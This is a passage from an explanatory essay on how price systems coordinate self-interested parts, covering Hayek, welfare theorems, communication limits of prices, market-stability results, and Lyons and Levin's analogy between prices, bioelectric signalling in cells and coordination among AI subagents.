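# Prices as cognitive glue: how a price system coordinates self-interested parts, and whether the analogy holds for AI

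## How prices make separate plans fit together

A price system is the whole set of prices at which the people and firms of an economy exchange goods and labour. Economists study it as a means of coordination. Millions of strangers who want different things mostly make plans that they can all carry out, although nobody designed the whole arrangement. Biologists and AI researchers are also interested in price systems, because a body and a team of AI agents each consist of many parts that must work together.

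Making even a pencil takes a great deal of coordination. In *Prices as Cognitive glue*, a talk followed by a discussion with the biologist Michael Levin, the independent researcher Benjamin Lyons traces a pencil back through what is needed to make it. Felling the tree takes a saw, the saw takes steel, and the steel takes ore, which may come from West Virginia while the tree stands in Oregon. The graphite, rubber and brass have supply chains just as long, spread over several countries and many years with no common timetable, but they all have to arrive in one place at one time. They arrive so reliably that people think nothing of snapping a pencil in half, and Lyons points out that nobody rushed to the shops for pencils when COVID-19 broke out.

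Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) told this story in the pencil's own voice before Lyons used it in the talk. Lyons adds a comparison with biology. The economy has no counterpart to the instructions that someone watching cells build a body would look for in DNA. Each firm along the way has its own managers and plans, but no plan covers the pencil from ore to shop. According to Lyons, the participants all respond to prices, and these responses bring their plans into line.

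### Plans, prices and relative scarcity

Economists describe a market with two curves, which are easiest to understand as sums of plans. The demand curve shows how many pencils, for example, everybody together would plan to buy at each price. The total rises as the price falls, because people plan to buy more when pencils are cheaper. The supply curve adds up plans to sell, and it rises with the price. In Lyons's made-up figures, buyers plan to buy about 20 pencils at $4 and sellers plan to sell about 30, so about ten go unsold and the sellers lack money they had counted on. At $2, buyers want about 35 and sellers offer about 16, so many buyers can't get the pencils they planned to buy. At the equilibrium price, which is between these two, both totals are about 25 and everyone can carry out their plans.

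Self-interest pushes the price toward the level at which buyers' and sellers' plans match, though it may not get there. A seller with unsold stock would rather cut the price than sell nothing, and a buyer who has gone without would rather offer more. Lyons uses the American gasoline shortage of the 1970s to show what happens when the price cannot move. Price controls held gasoline below that level, so drivers planned to buy more than the stations planned to sell, and people queued for hours at pumps that sometimes ran dry.

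Equilibrium in this sense depends on people's beliefs as well as on quantities. According to *Hayek's Epistemic Theory of Industrial Fluctuations*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1937 that equilibrium exists to the extent that people's economic beliefs agree with one another and with the facts. If everyone plans around a good harvest and the harvest is poor, their plans will fail even if they fit together.

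The two curves show only quantities and prices, not motives. One buyer needs pencils to write with and another uses them to make art, but both count the same way in the total. Because nobody has to disclose or defend their reasons, the same mechanism can serve people with any mixture of goals.

Prices also help each shopper judge what economists call relative scarcity, which is how hard one good is to obtain compared with another, given everyone's plans to use and supply both. Someone choosing between apples and oranges could hardly learn this by inspecting orchards. When more people plan to buy apples, or growers plan to sell fewer, apples become scarcer and their price rises. If the prices are accurate, apples at $2 and oranges at $1 mean that apples are twice as scarce. Prices of $4 and $2 would mean the same, since only the ratio counts. A shopper can then see which combinations of goods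 fit their budget and choose a favourite without considering what anyone else is buying.

### Hayek's problem

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy needs such a device because the relevant facts are scattered among separate people. If one mind held them all, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, but the actual problem is to use knowledge that is "not given to anyone in its totality". Hayek had in mind facts that scientific experts do not usually know, such as that a certain machine is standing idle, that somebody has surplus stock, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change from day to day. Compiling statistics also erases them, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

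Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person knows little beyond his own circumstances, but Hayek thought he needs remarkably little further information to fit his decisions to everybody else's. If a new use for tin turns up, or a source of tin disappears, the users of tin do not have to know which of the two happened. They only need to see from the higher price that tin has become scarcer relative to other things. They use less of it, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer, so their users look for replacements too, and the change spreads to the things people make from all of these materials. Hardly anyone knows the original cause. Hayek did not expect the adjustment to be perfect, but he marvelled that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction without an order from anyone.

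*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) distinguishes two problems in coordinating the parts of a system. The knowledge problem is that the parts do not know what is happening to the others, and the incentive problem is that self-interested parts would have no reason to make allowances even if they did. A price helps with both, because it gives people information and a reason to act on it. Alex Tabarrok illustrates this with roses in *A Price Is a Signal Wrapped up in an Incentive*. When the price of oil soared in the 1970s, most roses sold in the United States came from heated greenhouses in states such as New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Heating became more expensive, and so did roses, whose price was free to move, unlike that of gasoline, which people were queuing for. Some people gave chocolate instead. Entrepreneurs encouraged farmers in Kenya and Ecuador, where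 roses could grow without heating, to plant them, and invested in the transport to deliver them. The Kenyan farmers did not need to know anything about oil to respond to the better price by growing more roses, which eventually freed oil for uses with fewer substitutes, such as jet fuel.

### Three programs and twelve units of computing

Suppose a robot runs three programs, for vision, planning and speech, on a computer with 12 units of capacity. Each program benefits less from each further unit. If x is the amount a program already has, vision values a further unit at 10 − x, planning at 8 − x and speech at 6 − x. With 3 units, for example, vision would pay up to 7 per unit for a little more. Assume the programs can divide the units as finely as they like, and each takes the price as given.

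At a price p, vision requests capacity until one more unit is worth exactly p to it, so it requests 10 − p units. Planning requests 8 − p and speech 6 − p, for a total of 24 − 3p. The computer has 12 units, so requests match capacity when 24 − 3p = 12, which gives p = 4. Vision then gets 6 units, planning 4 and speech 2. At a price of 3 the programs would have requested 15 units, and at a price of 5 only 9.

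Now someone starts talking to the robot, and the value of a further unit to speech becomes 9 − x. At the old price, speech's demand rises from 2 units to 5, which brings total demand to 15. The price has to rise until total demand, 27 − 3p, equals the 12 units available, which gives p = 5.

| Program | Value of a further unit, before | Share at price 4 | Value of a further unit, after | Share at price 5 |
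|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10 − x | 6 | 10 − x | 5 |
| Planning | 8 − x | 4 | 8 − x | 3 |
| Speech | 6 − x | 2 | 9 − x | 4 |

Speech gains two units of capacity, one from vision and one from planning. Vision and planning each gave up a unit because the last one they held was no longer worth the higher price. Neither program received any message about speech or has any information about why the price rose. Lyons calls this kind of effect stress sharing.

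*Decomposition Methods*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides by Stephen Boyd, describes a standard procedure for problems of this form, which can move the price from 4 to 5. A coordinating program sets a price, and each part requests an amount at that price. The coordinator raises the price if the requests exceed the capacity and lowers it if they fall short, though never below zero. If it moves the price by 0.2 for every unit of excess, the price goes from 4 to 4.6, then to 4.84, then to about 4.94, and keeps approaching 5. The coordinator needs only the requests, not the value formulas. Engineers can manage data traffic in the same way. Boyd attaches a price to each link of a network, and each flow of data responds to the sum of the prices along its route. Unlike these systems, the pencil market has no coordinating program, and the buyers and sellers move the price themselves.

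A planner who knew everything would arrive at the same number. Adding up the falling values of vision's units gives a total of 10v − v²/2 for v units, and the other programs have similar totals. With q units for planning and s for speech, the planner's problem before anyone talks to the robot is to maximise

(10v − v²/2) + (8q − q²/2) + (6s − s²/2), subject to v + q + s = 12.

The usual method attaches a multiplier, λ, to the limit on capacity and looks for the point at which

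10 − v = 8 − q = 6 − s = λ.

The best allocation must meet this condition because, if a further unit were worth more to vision than to speech, the planner could raise the total by moving a little capacity from speech to vision. Adding the three equations gives 24 − 12 = 3λ, so λ = 4. The shares are again 6, 4 and 2. Their total value is 76, compared with 72 for an equal split of 4 units each.

Economists call this multiplier the shadow price of the resource. The encyclopedia article *Shadow Prices* defines it as how much the best attainable result changes when a constraint changes slightly. Here, a tenth of a unit of extra capacity would raise the total value by just under 0.4, or about 4 per unit. The price that balanced the requests is therefore also the value of slightly more capacity to the whole system. After speech's needs change, the shadow price is 5 and the total value is 85, compared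 with 82 if the programs had kept their old shares.

Hayek wrote that even a single controlling mind with all the data would have to attach a numerical index to each scarce resource and consult those numbers whenever it made a small adjustment. The planner and the market reach the same allocation, but the planner needs all three value formulas beforehand, while under a price each program needs only its own.

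Economists still argue over whether a powerful enough computer could close that gap. Daron Acemoglu of MIT has asked whether Hayek would accept central planning if planners had tremendously more computing power. Lynne Kiesling replied, in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, that the obstacle is planners' lack of access to other people's minds, and that people often discover what a thing is worth to them only when they face the choice. The robot example avoids this difficulty because its formulas exist from the start. It also assumes that value to vision and value to speech share one scale and so can be added.

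### Subagents, cognitive glue and externalities

Pencil makers, the robot's programs and the cells of a body are all subagents, which are parts of a larger system that have their own goals and some competence in pursuing them. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) uses the word for the cells, organs and molecular networks that make up an animal. The competence can be slight. For Lyons, a participant in a price system only has to rank the options it can afford and choose the top one. A shopper with $10, facing apples at $1 and oranges at $2, might compare ten apples with four apples and three oranges.

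Levin uses "cognitive glue" to mean the signals and rules that bind competent parts into a whole that pursues goals none of the parts has. His main example, in *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023), is the electrical signalling between cells.

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the price a person pays does not include. A driver, for instance, pays for fuel but usually not for the full effect of the carbon dioxide it releases. In the robot, suppose that vision's work heats the processor, and that each unit vision uses reduces the combined value planning and speech produce by 3. At the original price of 4, vision would still take 6 units, although the best shares would now be 4 for vision, 5 for planning and 3 for speech. Charging all three a price of 3 per unit, and vision an extra 3 per unit, would produce those shares.

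Researchers disagree about how far the comparison between markets and minds holds. Lyons and Levin (2024), in *Cognitive Glues Are Shared Models of Relative Scarcities*, call the price system the cognitive glue of the economy and argue that any cognitive glue must solve the same kind of problem in broadly the same way. Some computer scientists have used a related idea to build learning programs as small economies, whose parts pay one another for the right to act. Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues have proposed economic mechanisms as a safeguard against harm from AI agents, and Lyons and colleagues suggest that markets could help humans and AI systems to align with each other. Critics can accept the pencil and tin examples and still reject the comparison with minds. Duddy (2025), in *Ignorance and Humility*, describes the market as a whole greater than its parts but denies that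 it has goals of its own, and separate plans can fit together without serving a shared purpose. Evidence is also needed to settle whether prices do much of the coordinating in AI systems that run as economies, since a central program may be doing it instead, and whether AI agents buy and sell as the theory requires.

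## The economists' case: what a price can carry and when it fails

At a price of 4, the robot's three programs divided 12 units of computing exactly as an all-knowing planner would have. Economists have proved a version of this result for whole economies. They have also found economies in which prices never settle, and others in which no set of prices makes everyone's plans compatible.

### The first welfare theorem

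Economists call an allocation Pareto efficient if making one person better off would require making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The theorem rests on conditions that real economies meet only in part. Each buyer and seller must be too small to move prices. Everything people care about must have a price, which rules out externalities, and buyers must know the quality of what they buy. People must also always want a little more of something, so that they spend all their money.

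To prove this, suppose some other way of dividing the same goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the one they chose, because if it were cheaper, they could have bought it and spent the change on something that made them better off. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the old ones. But both sets contain the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same, and no such improvement can exist. The argument extends to production, because each firm has already chosen the plan that earns it the most at those prices.

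Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, give a version that applies to the robot, because it covers participants who measure every benefit in money. At a price of 4, the value of each program's share minus what it pays is 18 for vision, 8 for planning and 2 for speech. None of them can do better at that price. With an equal split, the figures would be 16, 8 and 0. The 12 units cost 48 in total however the programs divide them, so the split with the highest total value after payment also has the highest total value before payment.

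Efficiency in this sense is a modest standard. If one person owned everything, the allocation would be Pareto efficient, because any change would hurt the owner. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, also points out that the theorem shows only that prices are sufficient to confirm that an allocation is efficient, not that they are necessary. The second welfare theorem shows that, under further conditions, any efficient allocation has prices that would support it. But working out those prices takes full information about the economy, and anyone who had that could impose the allocation directly. Hayek's claim was about knowledge that nobody holds in full, so testing it meant comparing prices with every other way of communicating information.

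### How many numbers coordination takes

The economist Leonid Hurwicz made that comparison possible. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page traces mechanism design to his work of 1960. The field studies rules under which self-interested participants produce an outcome chosen in advance. Hurwicz treated any economic system as a mechanism in which people send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. A market and a planning office are both mechanisms, so one can compare how much information each has to transmit.

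Economists usually simplify the problem by imagining an announcer who knows the best outcome and has to prove that it is the best to an outsider who knows nothing. The announcer publishes a message, and each participant accepts or rejects it based only on their own circumstances. If everyone accepts, the outsider must be able to conclude that the outcome is efficient. In a competitive market, the message is a list of prices and trades, and each participant accepts if their trade is the best they can afford.

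To count the numbers in such a message, take an economy with N people and L goods. Only the ratios between prices matter, so L − 1 prices are enough. Each person's trades take another L − 1 numbers, because the last one follows from the budget. The final person's trades follow from everybody else's, since purchases must equal sales. The total is

(L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1).

For the robot, with three programs and two goods (computing and money), this gives three numbers, which are the price and any two of the shares. A village of four people trading three goods needs eight. Fully describing even one villager's preferences would mean covering every possible combination of goods, which in general no finite list of numbers can do.

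Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (1974) and Hurwicz (1977) showed that no mechanism can reach an efficient allocation with fewer numbers, at least in economies where goods are divisible and people prefer mixtures to extremes. Segal gives a simple reason. Imagine four villagers who each spend fixed fractions of their budget on the three goods. Two fractions determine the third, so it takes two numbers to describe each villager and eight to describe the village. No two such villages share an equilibrium, so each needs a different message, and seven numbers cannot encode eight that vary independently. James Jordan (1982) added that the competitive mechanism is the only one of this minimal size that also leaves nobody worse off than if they had refused to trade. The proofs have to exclude dictatorship, because giving everything to one person is efficient and requires no messages.

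This is the most precise form of Hayek's claim, and Lyons and Levin cite Mount and Reiter's paper in their own argument. The theorem comes with several qualifications. One is that messages must vary smoothly with circumstances. Mount and Reiter required this to rule out packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.1357 and 0.2468 become 0.12345678. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several definitions of informational efficiency and found that the theorem holds under some, including the one Walker considers best, but fails under others.

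A more serious qualification is that the count covers only checking an answer somebody already has, and finding the answer can take far longer. If a 20-bit message is enough to check an outcome with three participants, trying every possible message could take over three million bits. Segal describes an allocation problem that needs exponentially many questions if the procedure only quotes prices and asks people what they would buy, even though people can find the best outcome quickly by exchanging other kinds of message.

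People may also lie. Suppose Ann reports what an object is worth to her, and Bob then takes it if it is worth more to him. If both are honest, two short messages are enough to give the object to whoever values it more. But if Ann has to pay the amount she reported when she gets the object, she will report less than it is worth to her. She would have no reason to lie if she paid Bob's value instead, but then Bob would have to report it too. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, showed that mechanisms generally need more communication when they have to allow for this kind of strategic behaviour. In a large market, each person has little influence on the price and so little to gain from misreporting, but a system of three programs is too small for this to apply.

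### How clever the traders must be

The theorems describe people who always find the best bundle they can afford, and economists have tested in the laboratory how much depends on this. Edward Chamberlin (1948) let buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain in private. Prices were volatile, and the participants realised only part of the possible gains from trade. Vernon Smith (1962) instead let everyone hear every offer to buy or sell and every completed trade, an arrangement called a continuous double auction. Each seller had a private cost and each buyer a private value. Prices soon approached the point where the supply and demand curves crossed, although no participant knew either curve, and the traders achieved most of the possible gains.

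Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. The programs had no learning or memory. Their only restriction was that a buyer never bid more than the good was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than its cost. The markets had 12 traders, and graduate business students provided the human comparison, according to a survey by Ladley. The restricted programs achieved close to 100 percent efficiency, meaning that the total gain from their trades was nearly the largest possible. Gode and Sunder concluded that the structure of the auction was largely responsible. Programs without the restriction did much worse.

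Random offers work so well here because the pairs with most to gain tend to trade first, and the restriction prevents anyone from trading at a loss. A buyer who values the good at 100 draws bids from a wider range than one who values it at 40, so the first buyer is more likely to hold the highest bid at any moment. Sellers with low costs are likewise more likely to have the lowest offer.

Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that this restriction is not part of the auction. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint, but a budget of $100 would only stop a buyer from bidding more than $100. The buyer could still pay $90 for something worth $20 to them. An organiser could prevent this only by finding out what the good was worth to each buyer. The trader therefore decides whether to refuse a loss, and Gode and Sunder had written a minimum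 of self-interest into their programs.

Gjerstad and Shachat also show that prices in these simulations never settle. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for a slightly more capable program, which estimated from past trades how likely others were to accept an offer. So stable prices required some learning, but not much.

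The average price can also differ significantly from the equilibrium price when the supply and demand curves are not mirror images of each other, as Cliff and Bruten found in *Zero is Not Enough*. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the good at 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50. Random traders never trade below 50 and often trade well above it, so their average is too high. In a symmetrical market, errors above and below the equilibrium price roughly cancel out, which made the random traders look better at finding it than they were.

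Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, now describes some market outcomes as robust to traders' intelligence and others as sensitive to it. Erratic prices do little harm in a single auction as long as the right people trade, but they would do a great deal of harm in Hayek's tin example, because manufacturers in other industries judge from the price alone how scarce tin has become.

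All of these traders also knew for certain what the good was worth to them. The value of a share in a company, however, depends on facts that somebody has to discover, often at some expense. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices cannot reflect all such facts, because then nobody could profit from paying for research, and nobody would do any. In their model, prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, so those traders can earn a return on their research.

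Traders in a real market may not use information well either. Zhou, Mu and colleagues (2011), in *Investment Strategies Used as Spectroscopy of Financial Markets Reveal New Stylized Facts*, analysed trading in 43 stocks on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange during 2003. They simulated each person's trades 2,000 times, keeping the number and size of the trades in each stock but choosing the times at random. Random timing generally earned more than the traders' actual timing. But the simulated trades used prices set by real traders, so the result does not show that a market of random traders would produce equally good prices.

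### Whether prices settle

Boyd's coordinating program raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when demand falls short. This rule is the standard theory of how prices reach equilibrium. Economists call it tâtonnement, French for "groping", after Léon Walras's nineteenth-century account. As Greenwood (2007) recounts in *From market to non-market*, Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could set prices the same way. Hayek replied that the board would lack the necessary facts, because producers discover their true costs only by competing. But the rule may also fail even when everyone knows their own costs and values perfectly.

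In the robot, before anyone talks to it, excess demand (requests minus capacity) is 12 − 3p at price p. If the coordinator raises the price by k for each unit of excess demand, the next price is

p + k(12 − 3p).

Subtracting the equilibrium price of 4 from the new price gives (1 − 3k)(p − 4), so each round multiplies the error by 1 − 3k. The table starts from a price of 3.

| Step k | Error multiplied by | Price over the first four rounds | Result |
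|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3, 3.6, 3.84, 3.94 | Approaches 4 from below |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.13 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2/3 | −1 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | Alternates forever |
| 0.8 | −1.4 | 3, 5.4, 2.04, 6.74 | Moves further from 4 |

The price diverges from 4 whenever k is greater than 2/3. With k at 0.8, the swings stop growing only because no program can request a negative amount. The price ends up alternating between 0.25, at which the programs request almost twice the computer's capacity, and 9.25, at which the vision program requests three quarters of a unit and the others request nothing.

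A cautious coordinator would use small steps, but how small they must be depends on how strongly all the programs together respond to the price. With 30 programs like these instead of three, the limit on k would fall from 2/3 to 1/15. The coordinator would have to know the total response in advance or learn it from mistakes.

Adjusting prices in small steps is enough to balance supply and demand for a single good whose demand falls as its price rises, but it may not be enough for several goods. Herbert Scarf showed this in 1960 with an economy of three people. The first person owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns one unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts, and the third owns one unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1 in equal amounts. Supply equals demand when the three prices are equal, because each person then sells half a unit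 of the good they own and buys half a unit of the other good they want.

If each price rises or falls smoothly at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, two quantities stay constant. The sum of the squared prices is constant because people spend exactly what they earn, and some algebra shows that the product of the three prices is constant too. If prices begin at 1.2, 1 and 0.75, their squares add up to about 3 and their product is 0.9. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 3 would have a product of 1, so the prices can never become equal, as equilibrium requires, and they circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

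The people in Scarf's example never replace one good with another, however expensive it becomes. If a higher price for any one good always made people want more of every other good, prices would converge, and Segal notes that they would converge quickly. Hayek's tin users respond this way when they switch to other metals. But people use many goods together, such as cars and fuel, so a higher price for one reduces demand for the other.

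Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that rational behaviour by individuals does not rule out cases like Scarf's in a large economy. For almost any continuous pattern of excess demand in which only relative prices matter and people spend what they earn, there is a group of perfectly rational consumers whose combined plans follow that pattern, leaving aside prices close to zero. An economy can therefore have several equilibria, or a single one that prices never approach. The proof relies on choosing everyone's tastes and possessions freely, so it does not show that actual economies behave this badly. But rationality alone does not guarantee that prices converge, so an argument that they do has to appeal to facts about people's tastes and possessions.

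Better adjustment rules exist, but they need much more information. Donald Saari and Carl Simon showed in 1978 that a rule certain to work in all such economies must use nearly every response of demand for one good to the price of another. For 1,000 goods that is about a million numbers, which would undo much of the saving that Mount and Reiter found.

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by studying how hard an equilibrium is to compute. Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng (2009) studied economies in which each person's satisfaction is a simple sum of diminishing benefits from separate goods. They proved that finding an equilibrium in these economies is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the known general methods for finding one may take exponentially many steps. Most computer scientists believe that no fast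 method exists. If they are right, then, as the computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked, a market can't find the equilibrium quickly either, since the people in it are also carrying out a computation.

This result concerns the worst case, and the difficulty would hinder a central planner just as much. The robot avoids it because its programs measure all their benefits in money. Finding the equilibrium then means maximising a total, for which fast methods exist.

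### When no prices balance the plans

In all these examples an equilibrium exists, even if prices do not reach it. With increasing returns, where average cost falls as output grows, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose that designing a chip costs 100 and making each copy costs 1. At a price of 1 or less, a firm that takes the price as given plans to make nothing, because it could not recover any of the design cost. At any price above 1, each further copy adds to its profit, so it plans to make an unlimited number. No price makes its planned sales equal to what buyers want.

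Such industries do exist, but one firm or a few grow large enough to set prices, which the theorem assumes no firm can do. They charge more than 1, the cost of an extra copy, to recover the design cost, so some people who would have paid 1 go without. A price of 1 would let those people buy, but somebody else would have to pay for the design.

Goods that come in whole units cause a related problem. Suppose two programs compete for two identical processors. The first needs both, which are worth 3 to it together and nothing separately. The second needs only one, which is worth 2. The best allocation gives both to the first program. The second program will accept having none only if each processor costs at least 2. But then the pair costs at least 4, and the first program will not pay more than 3. A separate price of 2.5 for the pair would solve this.

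Nisan and Segal proved that such bundle prices are unavoidable in general. Any procedure that always finds the best way to divide L indivisible items between two people must reveal a price for each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles, which is more than a billion prices for 30 items. Announcing them all takes as much communication as having one person describe their preferences completely, so prices lose the advantage Hayek saw in them. Accepting a slightly worse allocation does not always help. For some preferences, even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as one lot takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. But when the items are substitutes, a single price for each item is enough.

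### Trading before prices settle

Defenders of markets can accept this mathematics and still doubt its relevance. People in real markets trade at whatever prices they can agree on, without waiting for an auctioneer to find the equilibrium, and conditions usually change before the market reaches one. On this view, how well a market adapts matters much more than whether it has a stable equilibrium. Hayek valued competition chiefly as a way to discover facts that nobody would otherwise know or use, and models that treat costs and tastes as already known leave out this discovery.

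The robot shows how much a partial adjustment can achieve. Once someone starts talking to it, moving from the old shares to the best ones raises the total value from 82 to 85. If vision and planning each sell speech only half a unit, the total still rises to 84.25. Half of the adjustment brings three quarters of the gain because the most valuable exchanges come first. An extra unit is worth about 7 to speech and about 4 to the others, so they can agree on many prices without finding the equilibrium price of 5.

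Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Reiter proved a general result of this kind in 1975. In their model, people make random proposals and accept only those that leave them no worse off. If there are no externalities and people can keep trading indefinitely, they eventually reach a Pareto efficient allocation without an equilibrium price to guide them. Approximation can also greatly reduce communication. Nisan and Segal found that dividing L identical items perfectly may require communicating L numbers, while coming within a fixed percentage of the best result takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of L.

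But in this defence, people trade at many different prices along the way. Some gain at others' expense, so the final allocation depends on who met whom and in what order. That allocation may be efficient, but it is not the one that the equilibrium prices would have produced. The process can also take unlimited time, so it is little help to someone who needs an answer today.

Trading out of equilibrium does not necessarily make prices stable, either. Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues (2004) had people trade in a version of Scarf's economy, using double auctions like Smith's. Participants traded at whatever prices they agreed on, without an auctioneer, but prices still circled the equilibrium in the direction that tâtonnement theory predicted. Smith's success with one good at a time is therefore weak evidence about markets in which goods depend on one another.

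If markets need only adapt well, the same standard applies to the alternatives. Segal constructs a case in which letting one of two people choose from a list of options almost always gives an efficient result. With about a thousand options, communicating the choice takes 10 bits, while finding prices to confirm it can take exponentially more.

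## Lyons and Levin's claim that every collective mind has something like prices

The theorems about prices concern people who trade goods. Lyons and Levin apply the price mechanism to the cells of an embryo and to any other "collective intelligence", their term for a collection of parts that solves problems none of them could solve alone. In a 2024 preprint, they offer the price system as a template for every cognitive glue. They repeated the argument in 2026 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, in an issue on world models that Safron, Levin and Klimaj introduced.

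In his talk, Lyons says he cannot prove this hypothesis but finds it plausible, although he thinks there is only one way to bind a collective together. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), a later statement of the theory, is less cautious. A "virtual governor" is a goal that a system behaves as if it had, although no part of the system holds it. According to the paper, the parts can only serve such a goal if they respond to shared signals. Without information about how far the whole was from where it should be, they would act the same way however far off it was, and so could not correct it.

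That argument is sound, but it establishes only that a collective needs feedback. In the paper's own example of a power grid, the frequency of the current falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and each generator responds by producing more. No generator buys anything or weighs one good against another. If this counts as having something like prices, the claim is so weak that few engineers would dispute it. But the title of the 2024 preprint refers to models of relative scarcities, which require at least two goods and some rate at which the parts give up one for the other. Jordan's theorem about mechanisms of minimal size does single out prices, but it applies to people who own goods and can refuse to trade, and it is not obvious that cells own goods or can refuse to trade them.

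### Cells and target shapes

Levin regards cells as agents with small goals, such as keeping their acidity or food supply within certain limits, that together achieve much larger ones. If a surgeon amputates the limb of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, at any point, the remaining cells rebuild what is missing and then stop. Lyons and colleagues also cite a 1956 experiment in which a tail grafted to an amphibian's flank slowly turned into a limb. Even the cells at the tip of the tail became fingers, although that end was undamaged. Lyons and colleagues infer that the tissue as a whole has a target shape, which no single cell has.

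In this account, electricity is the glue that coordinates cells. Every cell maintains a voltage across its membrane, and channels called gap junctions let current pass between neighbouring cells. Connected cells can hold a pattern of voltages that guides later growth. Using voltage-sensitive fluorescent dyes, researchers have seen an "electric face" on tadpoles, a pattern that the cells then follow as they build the features. Flatworm experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers change the pattern and observe the result. When they disturb the electrical network in flatworm fragments, some fragments grow a head at each end, without any change to their genes.

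Levin has also tried to measure how competent such systems are. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) compared how efficiently organisms and random search reach a goal. It modelled amoebae moving in response to chemicals and flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium. In these models, the organisms were between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficient than random search. These figures support describing living tissue as goal-directed, but a system can pursue a goal very efficiently without trading anything.

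### Stress sharing

Lyons and colleagues define stress as the distance between a system and its goal. Prices spread stress among shoppers as they did among the robot's programs. If someone's bread goes mouldy and they buy another loaf, the price rises slightly and other people buy a little less. Lyons points out that the signal also reaches sellers, who supply more because they benefit from a higher price.

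A small electrical circuit can produce much the same effect. Suppose three cells would settle at −70, −50 and −30 millivolts if each were alone. Their membranes conduct equally well, and gap junctions couple them so tightly that they share one voltage, V. Each cell drives a current in proportion to the gap between its own resting voltage and V. The currents have to add up to zero, because otherwise charge would build up and V would change:

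(−70 − V) + (−50 − V) + (−30 − V) = 0.

This gives V = −50. If an injury moves the third cell's resting voltage to 0, V rises to −40. The change also affects the two healthy cells, but it carries no information about which cell was hurt.

If E is a cell's resting voltage and I is its current, the circuit settles on the currents that maximise the sum of EI − I²/2 over all the cells, subject to the currents adding up to zero. The planner for the robot's three programs maximised a sum of the same form. V is the multiplier on that constraint, just as the price was for the robot, so a voltage is the shadow price of electric charge.

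Formal matches with prices are easy to find, so this one doesn't settle the matter in Lyons and Levin's favour. Three batteries wired together obey the same equations, and nobody considers them a mind. Evidence that cells form something like an economy would have to come from features that batteries lack.

### Signals without a sender

Lyons and colleagues think stress sharing works only if each part treats an incoming signal as being about itself. They call this memory anonymisation. When a cell passes on a trace of its physiological state, the receiving cell cannot physically distinguish it from a trace of its own past. In the bread market, shoppers notice and respond only to bread costing more than they expected, without feeling the hunger of the person with the mouldy loaf.

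A change in price leaves the buyer's own valuation unchanged. When someone started talking to the robot, the planning program still valued a further unit of capacity at 8 − x, and only the price changed. A shopper likewise knows that a higher price for bread came from outside, and likes bread as much as before. In the circuit, however, the neighbour's injury alters the voltage of the healthy cells themselves. Prices hide who caused a change, but they do not blur the boundary between people as shared voltages may between cells.

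Lyons and Levin recognise this difference. They do not want people to merge their memories as cells do. They argue that the economy depends on individuals who can, for example, notice that a town has no good pizza place and open one.

### Credit and control of form

A rat can learn to press a lever for food even though the cells that press it don't receive the food. The rat's body must therefore have some method of credit assignment, a way to work out which parts deserve reward for a joint result. Lyons and colleagues suggest that electrical signals spread both stress and favourable states through the body. They compare this to a baker, who profits from bread that other people enjoy.

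The baker's case is much clearer because the money goes to the person who made the loaf. A signal that spread through a tissue would reward idle cells along with useful ones. The comparison therefore needs an explanation of how the body directs reward to the useful cells. Programmers who build software markets have tackled this problem with explicit payments.

Lyons and colleagues also compare the two-headed flatworm with houses built under a window tax. The tax made windows expensive, so builders put in fewer. In both cases, somebody changed a signal and the parts determined the details of the response. Lyons says economists believe that changing prices could in principle make an economy do anything it is capable of. That claim is too strong, since no single price leads a price-taking chip maker with a large design cost to produce the right amount.

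The worm and the houses also differ in how long the change lasts. Once a government repeals a window tax, builders have no more reason to leave windows out. A two-headed worm grows two heads again whenever researchers cut it, with no further treatment. Some treated worms look normal but have an unstable target, so later cuts may produce either two-headed worms or more worms like themselves. An economy with several equilibria would be a better match than a taxed one, because a temporary shock could move it from one equilibrium to another and leave it there.

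### Larger goals and a shared model

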